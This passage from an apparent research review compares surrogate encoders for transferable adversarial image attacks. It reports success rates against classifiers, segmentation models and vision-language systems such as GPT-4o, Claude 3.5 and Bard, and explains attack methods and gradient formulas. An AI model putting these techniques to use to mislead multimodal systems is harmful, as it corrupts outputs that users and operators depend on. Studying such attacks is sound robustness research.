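Hu and colleagues also state that further training on ImageNet can make an image-text encoder a stronger surrogate, but their table gives little support for this. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L was stronger against both versions of CAT-Seg and both of SED, but weaker against all three versions of FC-CLIP. No score changed by more than 3.4 points, and the average fell only from 11.2 to 10.8.

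Although the fine-tuned encoder was last trained to classify ImageNet images, it remained a far better surrogate than the ordinary ImageNet classifier, which left an average of 31.1. Training on class labels evidently does not make an encoder a poor surrogate if it has first learned from captioned web images.

What it gained from that earlier training is unclear, because LAION and ImageNet differ in their images as well as in the objectives used with them. Hu and colleagues credit a combination of web-scale data, the matching objective and the training configuration. Researchers can separate these factors. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same images, but they compared how useful the encoders are in vision-language systems, not how well attacks transfer.

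A bigger problem is that all seven target systems contain an encoder descended from CLIP, so attacks from the image-text surrogate may have transferred better because it resembles the targets, regardless of whether its objective helps in general. None of the seven answers in words, either. In the main experiments, attacks from the image-text ViT-B lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.1% to 37.6%, a much smaller relative loss than most of the segmentation systems suffered. Hu and colleagues suggest that systems like LLaVA can partly guess an answer from the wording of the question. They did not test attacks from the classifier on LLaVA.

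### When the targets are classifiers

In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who knows nothing about the target, including what it was trained on. They argue that such an attacker needs an all-purpose surrogate, trained on images varied enough to cover whatever the target may have learned, and CLIP, with its 400 million image-text pairs, is a natural candidate.

In their first experiment, CLIP was a worse surrogate than an ImageNet classifier, which contradicted their claim. Both surrogates used the ResNet-50 architecture, and the targets were networks that classify flowers, cars, pets, food and other subjects. Hu and colleagues used much the same design and got the opposite result.

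Zhang, Qiu and colleagues attribute CLIP's vulnerability to adversarial attacks to its margins. An image's margin is its similarity to the correct label minus its similarity to an incorrect one. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, CLIP separated cats from dogs well but placed similar breeds close together. An attack can presumably make such an encoder mistake one breed for a similar one with a change too small to mislead another network.

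They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images with a loss that widens the margins. With a fine-tuned CLIP as surrogate instead of the ImageNet classifier, four existing attacks lowered an EfficientNet target's accuracy by about 6 more points on average. The complete MF-CLIP method lowered it by 53.6 points, compared with 24 to 28 for those four attacks using the fine-tuned encoder. But MF-CLIP also trains a separate network to generate the perturbations, so much of its lead may not come from the surrogate. A CLIP model fine-tuned on class labels is also partly a supervised classifier, so its success is weak evidence for image-text training.

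Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, ran three published attacks with each kind of surrogate. The goal was to make ImageNet classifiers predict one chosen class. The last row shows their own attack, UnivIntruder, which needs a text encoder and so has no classifier version. All figures are average success rates in percent.

| Attack | ImageNet ResNet-50 as surrogate | CLIP ViT-B/32 as surrogate |
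|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6 | 9.4 |
| FFT | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| CGNC | 66.9 | 28.2 |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7 |

With the same attack, the classifier was between two and six times as successful as CLIP. The comparison favored the classifier, which shares its training images, its list of classes and often its type of architecture with the targets. Against vision transformers, whose architecture was more similar to CLIP's, the classifier had almost no lead with two of the attacks. With CGNC, CLIP was more successful, at 60.7% compared with 27.5% for the classifier.

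UnivIntruder closes the gap by changing the attack. It measures how the perturbation shifts the image's embedding, then compares that shift with the shift in text embedding from the image's label to the attacker's chosen class and to every other class. This makes CLIP a classifier over the target model's labels. When Xu and colleagues left the other classes out of the comparison, success on ResNet targets fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, average success was 51.5%, an 18-point difference between two image-text encoders.

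In these experiments and the segmentation ones, perturbations tended to transfer better when the surrogate resembled the target and when the attack was designed for that surrogate. The results do not establish that training an encoder to match images with captions makes perturbations more transferable in general. The MF-CLIP result is the best hint that the objective itself matters, because its targets classified images from datasets other than ImageNet, though such networks often start from ImageNet weights.

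### Classifiers against CLIP and vision-language systems

Classifiers are also useful for attacking CLIP. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that query the target repeatedly and receive only its predicted label. Queries normally make it hard to tell how much a surrogate contributes, but this study uses a run without a surrogate as its baseline.

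The attack searches for the direction in which the smallest change flips the label. It tests random adjustments to the current direction to find out how to improve it. A surrogate model's gradient, called a prior, provides one more adjustment to test. The Prior-OPT version measures how much that adjustment helps on the target model and weights it accordingly.

The target was CLIP ViT-L/14, set up to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Without a prior, the attack succeeded on 19.4% of images within 10,000 queries. The success rate rose to 51.4% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the prior, 58.9% with the ImageNet-trained transformer ConViT, and 89.8% with five ImageNet classifiers.

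So the gradients of classifiers contain information about CLIP's gradients, despite the different objectives and data, though the amount may be small. By Ma and colleagues' formula, a prior improves the gradient estimate for a 224-by-224-pixel image once its cosine similarity with the true gradient exceeds about 0.002. A surrogate can easily exceed that threshold and still be too weak for an attack that never queries the target. The experiment also had no image-text encoder among its priors, so it doesn't show whether such encoders make better surrogates than classifiers.

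Attacks built on a supervised classifier can transfer to vision-language systems without querying them. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes untargeted attacks that use a single ImageNet ResNet-50 against twelve such systems. Each system had to name the main object in one word. Average success ranged from 28.1% with the weakest of eight attacks to 66.5% with the strongest, which reached 59.7% on GPT-4o and 70.0% on GPT-5.2. These rates may include pictures that the systems would have misnamed without an attack. The strongest attack also spoiled 76.0% of the captions that six commercial systems wrote. A caption counted as spoiled if a judging model scored its agreement with the clean image's caption below 8 out of 10. A caption that gets the main object or action wrong should score below 8, while an error in the background alone should not.

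Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have no obvious connection to CLIP. Unlike LLaVA, they have their own encoders, as Zhang and colleagues note in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. In all eight cases, the ResNet-50 attacks succeeded less often on LLaVA than on Qwen2.5-VL or the InternVL system. The strongest attack succeeded 60.9% of the time on LLaVA, 70.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72.3% on the InternVL system. Perturbations computed on CLIP-based models showed the opposite pattern in a small test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on multimodal agents. Their rounded success rates were 82% on CLIP itself, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, the encoder in InternVL.

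The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so the 72% and the 39% are not comparable, and neither study ran a classifier and CLIP side by side. Xu and colleagues come closest to that comparison on commercial systems. At a budget of 16, UnivIntruder made Claude 3.5 name the chosen class for 80% of images and GPT-4o for 54%, while four older attacks succeeded on 1% to 11%. Those rates include answers that also named the original object. Without such answers, the rate for GPT-4o is 16%. UnivIntruder differs from the older attacks in its method as well as its surrogate, so its higher success rates cannot be attributed to CLIP alone.

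## Self-supervised encoders as surrogates

Self-supervised encoders learn without labels or captions, so attacks built on them test whether learning from images alone makes a network sensitive to the same changes as other networks. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind. It compares two transformers trained with DINO, which trains a network to match different views of the same picture, with a supervised transformer and ResNet-50, a supervised convolutional network. All four models classified ImageNet pictures, so the DINO encoders had a classification layer on top, and the attack worked through that layer with a budget of about 8. The table gives each target's accuracy in percent.

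| Target | No attack | Attack from DINO ViT-S | Attack from DINO ViT-B | Attack from supervised ViT-B | Attack from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S | 76.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 47.1 | 65.2 |
| DINO ViT-B | 77.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 68.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 80.2 | 41.1 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 59.7 | 0.1 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervision increases transfer between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions. Attacks computed on the DINO ViT-B lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, compared with 16 points for attacks computed on the supervised ViT-B. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 lowered the DINO model's accuracy by 9.5 points and the supervised model's by 5.3. DINO was also the better surrogate for transfer between the two ViT-B models. Attacks computed on it lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 49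 points, while attacks computed on the supervised model lowered DINO's by 30.

The sample includes only one convolutional network and one supervised transformer. DINO's weakness as a target may also account for some of the effect. When an attacker with full access took only one large step at the same budget, the DINO ViT-B kept 1.8% accuracy and the supervised one 17.3%. That might explain why ResNet-50's perturbations hurt DINO more, but not why DINO's perturbations do more damage to ResNet-50.

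Rando and colleagues also plotted DINO's vectors for the attacked images. These vectors still lay close to those of other images from their true class, even though the classification layer misclassified every attacked image. An attack on a classifier only has to push the vector across a decision boundary, which may be close. A vision-language system has no such boundary for the attacker to aim at, so experiments that attack the vectors themselves are more relevant.

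### Eighteen encoders and two kinds of attack

Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 encoders trained with seven methods: DINO, DINOv2, MAE, MSN (masked siamese networks), I-JEPA, CAE and iBOT. MSN matches views as DINO does, but hides part of one view, so the student must predict the whole-image vector from an incomplete image. I-JEPA predicts hidden regions as MAE does, but predicts vectors that describe them instead of their pixels. CAE also uses masked prediction, and iBOT, like DINOv2, combines it with view matching. All the encoders were trained on ImageNet except DINOv2, which has a larger training set.

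Pulfer and colleagues' task-agnostic attack makes the altered image's vectors less similar to the original's, without using information about what a later system does with them. A task-specific attack works through a trained classification or segmentation layer, as in the 2022 study. To compare the two fairly, they fixed the image quality at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. This limit is strict compared with many attacks on commercial systems, which allow every pixel value to change by up to 16.

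With full access to a small DINOv2 encoder, they obtained these scores on the PascalVOC dataset:

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Through the classification layer | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation layer | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| On the whole-image vector | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On both kinds of vector | 2.0 | 13.3 |

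The attack on the patch vectors did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. On segmentation, it lowered the score by 69.8 points, compared with 72.2 for the segmentation attack. The segmentation attack left 40.6% of classifications correct, so it was much less effective on a task it wasn't designed for. Attacks on DINOv2's vectors also ruined image retrieval. On the easier queries in a test of finding photographs of the same Oxford building, the small encoder's mean average precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6.

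Pulfer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on all 18 encoders and tested them on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For the four DINOv2 encoders, attacking the vectors lowered accuracy to between 0.2% and 1.5%, further than attacking through the classifier did. The vector attacks were weaker than the classifier attacks on I-JEPA and the two larger MAE encoders. They left I-JEPA with accuracies of 25.2% and 23.8%, compared with about 5% and 6% under the classifier attacks, and the MAE encoders with 17.5% and 14.5%, compared with 4.9%.

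Pulfer and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. A plausible reason is that linear classifiers have trouble extracting object identity from MAE's vectors, so an attack can turn a vector a long way without disturbing the few directions the classifier relies on. Object identity is easy to extract from DINOv2's vectors, so almost any large movement of them changes the classifier's prediction. I-JEPA may resemble MAE in this respect, but the evidence is weaker because Pulfer and colleagues had only very large I-JEPA encoders. They found larger models harder to attack in general, and the smallest MAE encoder showed almost no gap between the two attacks (6.2% and 5.9%). Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest DINOv2 encoder has over a billion parameters and its accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

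### Transfer from one self-supervised encoder to another

The same experiments measured transfer between every pair of encoders. The next table gives the Imagenette accuracy of four ViT-B targets after attacks on the surrogate's vectors. The surrogates are also ViT-B models, except I-JEPA, which these experiments include only in larger sizes. A dash means the surrogate and target are the same network.

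| Attack computed on | DINO | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| DINO | – | 66.0 | 58.1 | 88.0 |
| MSN | 64.6 | – | 60.5 | 88.7 |
| MAE | 84.1 | 85.1 | – | 90.5 |
| I-JEPA ViT-H (patch size 14) | 83.8 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 89.8 |
| I-JEPA ViT-G (patch size 16) | 81.8 | 84.4 | 64.6 | 89.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 69.7 | – |

Perturbations computed on DINO lowered MSN's score by about 20 points, and those computed on MSN lowered DINO's by about as much. They lowered MAE's score by 13 and 11 points, respectively. Perturbations computed on MAE lowered the scores of DINO and MSN by less than one point each and had no measurable effect on DINOv2. Attacks through the classification layers produced the same imbalance, with a 17-point drop for MAE under DINO's attack and a 3-point drop for DINO under MAE's. These results fit the expectation that perturbations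 computed on MAE would have little effect on networks that recognise objects and scenes.

Pulfer and colleagues are more cautious, describing transfer as rare and without a clear pattern, though more likely between encoders trained by the same method. That may partly reflect shared weights or outputs, because DINOv2's smaller models were trained to imitate the largest one. Perturbations from the largest model reduced the next-largest model's score to 39.3%, while those from the smallest left it at 90.5%.

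The comparison is harder to interpret because DINOv2 has patch size 14, while the DINO, MSN and MAE encoders in the table have patch size 16. DINOv2's isolation could therefore come from its patch grid or its training images as easily as from its objective. Within the MAE family, perturbations from the patch-16 ViT-L encoder lowered the ViT-B encoder's score by 16 points, but those from the patch-14 ViT-H encoder lowered it by only 4. I-JEPA's patch-16 encoder was likewise the better surrogate of its pair against DINO and MAE. However, a matching patch size does not ensure strong transfer. Perturbations from the DINOv2 ViT-B left the patch-14 I-JEPA encoder at 71.1%, and no other encoder's attack left it above 71.5%.

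The strict budget also hides vulnerabilities that the encoders share. Pulfer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment at 32 decibels, which allows changes about two and a half times as large, with iBOT as the surrogate. The ordinary vector attack still left DINOv2 with 85.5% accuracy and MSN with 75.1%. They then used an optimiser that transforms parts of the image at each step, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact version of the image. Accuracy fell to 39.2% for DINOv2, 17.9% for MSN and 13.5% for MAE. They did not repeat this test with MAE or I-JEPA as the surrogate, so the near-zero transfer from those encoders might also improve with a larger budget and a better optimiser.

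### Fourteen objectives on one architecture

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested their attack, AdvEncoder, on encoders from 14 training methods, including DINO but not MAE, and held the architecture constant at ResNet-18. AdvEncoder trains a network to produce one perturbation that works on any picture. The perturbation pushes the encoder's vectors away from their original positions and changes the image's fine texture (its high-frequency content). The targets were image classifiers and image retrieval systems.

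In most of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on the same encoder that the target contained, so the results concern each encoder's vulnerability more than its value as a surrogate. Among encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, the average success rate ranged from 61% for MoCo v2+ to 88% for SupCon, which uses labels to decide which images to match. Among encoders trained on ImageNet, SupCon had the lowest average, 67%, and MoCo v2+ was in the middle at 73%. Because SupCon was the most vulnerable objective on one dataset and the least vulnerable on the other, a ranking from a single dataset is weak evidence of how the objectives compare in general.

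Zhou and colleagues also report effective transfer between encoders with different training methods, in tests on traffic-sign classifiers. Their results are better for an attacker than those of Pulfer and colleagues, but the experiments differ in budget, architecture and type of perturbation.

The two groups' results also differ for targets whose developers have trained the encoder further. Zhou and colleagues found that AdvEncoder remained effective after they retrained a whole MoCo v2+ encoder for a new task. When Pulfer and colleagues fully retrained encoders on ImageNet, perturbations computed on the public versions left accuracy at 92.4% for DINOv2, 87.3% for MAE and 84.5% for MSN. When the retraining instead used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns small additions to them, the same perturbations reduced accuracy to between 10% and 16%. AdvEncoder's larger budget, which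 allows each pixel value to change by up to 10, may explain the difference between the two groups' results.

### A generator trained against DINO and MAE

MAE looks nearly useless as a surrogate in the transfer table above. Wu and colleagues got much better results from MAE with dSVA, which jointly attacks DINO's structural features and MAE's textural features.

The method trains a generator, a network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation for it. During training, the original and altered pictures both pass through DINO and MAE, whose weights stay fixed. In each encoder, the method compares the original's attention features with the altered picture's. Patches that receive more of the encoder's attention count for more in the comparison. Training then adjusts the generator to lower

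L = λ L_DINO + (1 − λ) L_MAE

where L_DINO and L_MAE are the similarities measured in the two encoders, and λ, set at 0.5, balances them. Once trained, the generator can perturb a new picture in a single pass, without any further use of DINO or MAE.

The two encoders are unusually well matched, since both use the ViT-B architecture with patch size 16 and were trained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues chose the original DINO over DINOv2 to keep the training data comparable. Every target was an image classifier. The targets without special defences were six convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, five transformers, including Swin-B and PiT-B, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives the average percentage of images that fooled the targets in each group. The budget was 10 in every row except the last, where it was 16.

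| Targets | DINO alone | MAE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | 78.8 | 83.4 | 91.7 |
| Five transformers | 45.9 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.8 | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| Six convolutional networks with older defences | 63.1 | 46.3 | 73.3 |
| Eight networks with stronger defences | 19.1 | 13.8 | 18.2 |

Averaged over the 12 undefended targets, attacks trained against DINO alone succeeded on 65.1% of images, those trained against MAE alone on 66.4%, and those trained against both (dSVA) on 79.5%. Each encoder was the better surrogate for six of the targets, and the combination beat both on all 12. DINO and MAE seem to contribute different things, but Wu and colleagues did not train a generator against two DINO encoders or two MAE encoders, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second surrogate.

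They found that success rose as they increased MAE's share of the loss from a tenth to a half, and concluded that texture deserves more weight because networks rely heavily on fine detail. Results on the defended targets support a narrower version of this claim. DINO was a better surrogate than MAE against these targets, most of which had been trained on adversarial images. On the eight with the strongest defences, adding MAE slightly lowered the average success rate. Networks trained to resist small perturbations may depend less on the fine patterns that MAE contributes.

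One of the explanations based on structure and texture is not well supported. Wu and colleagues credit DINO's sensitivity to shape for its success on photographs of house numbers. Without the attention weighting, DINO's attacks on these photographs succeeded 12.9% of the time and MAE's 6.8%. But when the encoders processed patches at half the usual spacing, DINO's rate fell to 6.5% and MAE's rose to 9.1%.

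### Why MAE does well in one study and badly in another

The choice of which features to attack probably explains much of the disagreement about MAE. Pulfer and colleagues attacked encoder outputs, which had worked best in their attacks with full access to the network. Wu and colleagues attacked the next-to-last layer, because transfer improved with depth for both encoders and then dropped at the last layer. They also found that MAE transferred much worse when they attacked a layer's full output instead of its attention queries. MAE's last layers prepare vectors for a decoder that reconstructs pixels, and changes to those vectors may have no counterpart in a network that was not trained to reconstruct images.

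*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) offers some support for this explanation. In that study, MAE was easier to fool than other pretrained transformers, and the perturbations shifted MAE's vectors most in the last three layers. An attacker may therefore easily mislead MAE with changes that affect only MAE. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the only cause, because dSVA also had a larger budget than the other transfer study and used a generator trained on more than a million images.

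It is also uncertain how much self-supervision itself helps. Wu and colleagues' own attack, dSVA, transferred less well from a supervised transformer than from DINO or MAE models of the same architecture. Yet CDA, an older generator-based attack, averaged 75.6% on the 12 undefended targets with a supervised ViT-B as its surrogate, about ten points above dSVA with DINO or MAE alone and four points below the joint version. BIA, another older attack, averaged only 26.1% with a supervised ViT-B. The choice of attack thus mattered more than whether the surrogate was supervised or self-supervised. Similarly, the cosine loss accounted for most of CLIP's advantage in Hu and colleagues' segmentation experiments.

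### Missing tests on vision-language systems

All the transfer results above concern classifiers, segmentation models or image retrieval. Pulfer and colleagues attacked a vision-language system, PaliGemma, and reduced the CIDEr score of its captions from 131.4 to 16.4 at 40 decibels. But they computed the perturbations on PaliGemma's own SigLIP encoder, so the experiment involved neither a self-supervised surrogate nor transfer between encoders.

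A literature search found no direct test of MAE as a surrogate against a vision-language system. The same-architecture comparison by Hu and colleagues is not such a test, because it used no self-supervised surrogate and its targets were segmentation systems. Recent attacks on vision-language systems that include a self-supervised surrogate tend to use DINOv2 in a mixed ensemble. For example, *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two CLIP encoders. Tests of encoders related to I-JEPA also address other questions. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) measures how well such encoders for chest X-rays withstand damaged and adversarial images, so the encoders are targets rather than surrogates.

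Developers have little reason to build vision-language systems on MAE. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks pairings of vision encoders and language models by benchmark scores. Pairings with MAE encoders of up to three billion parameters placed between 195th and 210th, alongside several with the original DINO. An attacker who used MAE as a surrogate would therefore rarely face a system with an encoder of the same family, and would depend on the kind of transfer across objectives that was weakest for MAE in Pulfer and colleagues' experiments.

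## Captioning models and complete vision-language models as surrogates

Models trained on captioned images usually contain text-processing parts as well as an image encoder, so the attacker has to decide how much of the model to compute the gradient through. The simplest choice is to use only the image encoder, as *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* did with the captioning model BLIP-2, one of three surrogates in its attack on Bard. The attacker can also use a fused image-text model such as ALBEF or TCL, which encodes the image and the text separately and then passes both through a joint encoder that predicts whether they match. A third option is to use a complete vision-language model such as LLaVA and compute the gradient from the words of its answer back through the language model to the pixels.

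The choice of surrogate affects what an attack tests. BLIP-2's developers, for example, kept its image encoder frozen while they trained the parts that connect it to language, so an attack on that encoder alone does not test the captioning objective.

### What the text side adds to the gradient

In all three cases the gradient with respect to the pixels has the form

g = Jᵀu

where J records how much each pixel affects each component of the encoder's vectors, and u records how much each component affects the attacker's loss. J depends only on the encoder and the image. The text side can change only u. When the attacker matches one image to another, u comes from comparing the encoder's own vectors. In a fused model it can also depend on a caption and on the weights of the joint encoder. In a complete model, u has come back through every layer of the language model and the connector.

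Computing the gradient through the surrogate's language model can help if the target model uses the encoder's vectors in the same way, and can hurt if it doesn't. Suppose an encoder's output has two components, the attack can move it a distance of 1 in any direction, and the target image differs from the original equally in both. Matching the images' encoder outputs moves each component by about 0.71. If the surrogate's language model uses only the first component, following the gradient through the complete model moves that component by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The effect then rises from 0.71 to 1 on a target model that also uses only the first component, but falls from 0.71 to 0 on one that uses only the second.

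Zhang and colleagues describe such end-to-end attacks as typically specific to one model. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that images optimised through whole vision-language models rarely transferred to others.

### Matching an image to text or to another image

The loss can also use text without a language model. One example is text matching, which Zhao and colleagues compared with image matching on CLIP. They doubted that text matching would be reliable because earlier research suggested that vision-language models treat a caption somewhat like an unordered bag of words. They ran the same comparison on a second CLIP encoder, BLIP (another captioning model), BLIP-2 and ALBEF. The scores below are similarities to the chosen text, as measured by each surrogate.

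| Surrogate | Unrelated photograph | Picture generated from the text | Photograph perturbed towards that picture | Photograph perturbed towards the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

Image matching raised the photograph's score almost to the generated picture's on every surrogate. Text matching raised it to 1.7 times the generated picture's score on BLIP-2 and 4.6 times on ALBEF. Text matching therefore still overshoots when a captioning or fused model replaces CLIP. These scores come from the surrogates themselves, so they don't measure how well either kind of matching transfers.

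*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) tested two attacks on a commercial system at a budget of 16. One pushed the image's embedding away from the original's in several vision encoders. The other pushed complete models towards writing a chosen sentence. The study's code release, *Attack Bard* (Dong, 2023), lists success rates of 22% for the embedding attack and 10% for the text attack. The comparison favours encoders, but the text attack had a harder goal because it was targeted and the embedding attack was not.

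### ALBEF and TCL

Comparing ALBEF with TCL comes close to isolating the effect of the training objective. Both have a 12-layer vision transformer with patch size 16, a six-layer text encoder and a six-layer joint encoder. Both learned from captioned images, but TCL (triple contrastive learning) adds contrastive losses within each modality to the matching of images with text. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured transfer between these models and two CLIP models in *Set-level Guidance Attack*. The models had to pick the right caption for a photograph from a large collection, and an attack succeeded if a correct caption no longer ranked first. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2 and replace one word of the caption. The table gives success rates in percent on photographs from Flickr30K.

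| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 97.2 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| TCL | 48.9 | 98.4 | 33.9 | 37.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 99.1 | 38.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 11.4 | 14.9 | 31.2 | 99.2 |

Attacks lost about half their strength when transferred between ALBEF and TCL, even though the two models have the same architecture. They still transferred about three times as well between these two models as they did to them from either CLIP model. The choice of surrogate made little difference against the CLIP targets.

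Much of that comes from the replaced word. Replacing a word chosen with ALBEF, without changing the image, fooled CLIP's ViT-B/16 29.3% of the time and TCL 12.6%. When a standard gradient attack altered only the image, ALBEF's perturbations succeeded on 52.5% of images against ALBEF itself and 3.1% against TCL. TCL's perturbations succeeded on 77.9% against TCL itself and 6.2% against ALBEF. For an attacker who cannot change the text, these image-only transfer rates are the relevant ones, and they are far below the 45% and 49% in the table.

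The difference in objectives may not be the cause. Two copies of ALBEF trained from different random starting weights would also differ, and the experiment did not measure how much strength an attack loses between networks with the same objective. The result does show that a shared architecture is not enough for full transfer.

Lu and colleagues also ran the image-only attack on the image encoder's vectors and on the joint encoder's vectors. Comparing the two nearly isolates what the text side adds.

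| Surrogate | Vectors attacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the other fused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | Image encoder, all vectors | 62.5 | 5.5 |
| ALBEF | Joint encoder, all vectors | 36.0 | 1.8 |
| ALBEF | Image encoder, summary vector | 52.5 | 3.1 |
| ALBEF | Joint encoder, summary vector | 30.8 | 2.5 |
| TCL | Image encoder, all vectors | 45.1 | 3.9 |
| TCL | Joint encoder, all vectors | 52.1 | 4.4 |
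| TCL | Image encoder, summary vector | 77.9 | 6.2 |
| TCL | Joint encoder, summary vector | 37.4 | 2.9 |

The image encoder gave better transfer in three of the four pairs, but in those three it also gave the stronger attack on the surrogate. In all eight rows, transfer was between 5% and 9% of the success on the surrogate. Attacks through the joint encoder were therefore mostly weaker, with little sign that their effects were more specific to one model. A joint encoder is much smaller than a language model, so this finding may not extend to complete systems.

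Text-guided attacks can also transfer poorly partly because they rely on a single caption, not only because the models differ. Each photograph in the collection has about five correct captions, and an attack that pushes the image away from one of them in ALBEF's space may leave it close to another in TCL's. Lu and colleagues tested this with Co-Attack, an older method guided by a single caption. Among images that no longer matched any of their captions in ALBEF, 50.5% still matched one of the other captions in TCL. When they pushed the image away from several captions at once and at several image sizes, that share fell to 28.9%, and overall success on TCL rose from 15.2% to 45.4%.

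### Removing the surrogate's own bias

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the part of the gradient that depends on the image from the part that depends on the surrogate. They computed perturbations on a CLIP vision transformer starting from a real photograph, random noise, and the dataset's average image, and added each perturbation to the real photograph. All three worked on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, the perturbations from noise and the average image lost more of their strength than those from the photograph. They retained more of it on CLIP's convolutional encoder.

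Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradients when they plotted the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and each target's. Similarity to ALBEF and TCL was higher for perturbations from the photograph than for those from noise or the average image. For perturbations with little picture content, the surrogate's gradient was more similar to that of CLIP's convolutional encoder than to those of the fused models.

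They call the part that doesn't depend on the picture surrogate-specific bias, but the name may be too narrow. CLIP's two encoders have different architectures but the same training objective, so a bias that carries over between them seems to belong to the CLIP family rather than to a single surrogate. This is some of the better evidence that training affects the gradients of different networks in similar ways. The similarity can't be attributed entirely to the objective, because the two encoders also learned from the same images.

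To remove the bias, Yu and colleagues compute an ordinary gradient g_m and a reference gradient g_r. The reference gradient comes from a perturbation optimised on a slightly noisy average image. They then subtract most of what the two have in common:

d = g_m − β c g_r, with c = max(g_m · g_r, 0) / ‖g_r‖²

where β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose g_m is +3 at some pixel, of which +4 lies along the reference gradient and −1 comes from everything else. With β at 0.9, the corrected value is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so the pixel's preferred direction reverses. The actual step adds d to another, uncorrected gradient before taking the sign.

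On MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the complete method succeeded 95.2% of the time from ALBEF to TCL and 75.8% from the CLIP transformer to ALBEF. On Flickr30K the rates were 97.7% and 61.5%. The attacker could again replace a word, but the budget was 8, compared with 2 in the 2023 experiment. The larger budget greatly improved transfer between the two fused models but did little for transfer from a fused model to CLIP. On Flickr30K, Lu and colleagues' older method reached 87.4% from ALBEF to TCL, nearly double its earlier rate, but only 37.1% from ALBEF to the CLIP transformer, up from 33.4%.

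The correction narrowed that gap more. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it raised success against the CLIP transformer from 56.9% to 70.1% and against the convolutional CLIP from 59.3% to 70.9%. Success against TCL fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. The surrogate's weights stayed the same, so a substantial part of the gap came from how the attack used the gradient and was not a fixed consequence of the surrogate's training.

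The size of the gain is less certain. Yu and colleagues chose a correction strength of 0.9 because it worked best on these targets, which a real attacker could not test. At 1.0, success on the CLIP transformer dropped to 63.9%. Every other strength they tried beat no correction by at least four points on both CLIP targets. The paper also gives two different figures for transfer from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K, 97.7% and 91.9%, with what appear to be the same settings, so differences of a few points mean little.

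In a separate check with ALBEF as the surrogate, Yu and colleagues measured how well the difference between the method's final perturbation and its uncorrected branch lined up with each target's gradient. The average cosines were 0.0082 for TCL and about 0.001 for the two CLIP models. Two random directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Yet the final perturbation raised TCL's loss on 99.1% of images and the CLIP models' on 76% to 79%, evidently because even weak agreement with the target's gradient adds up over so many pixels.

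Perturbations built on ALBEF also had some effect on systems that answer in words. The corrected attack had success rates of 67.5% on GPT-4o and 67.7% on Claude 3.5, compared with 58.7% and 52.7% for an older attack built on the same surrogate. An answer counted as a success if its CLIP similarity fell below the average for unaltered images. Many unaltered images would also fall below that average, so these rates are more useful for comparing the two attacks than for judging how often either misled the system.

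### Gradients through complete models

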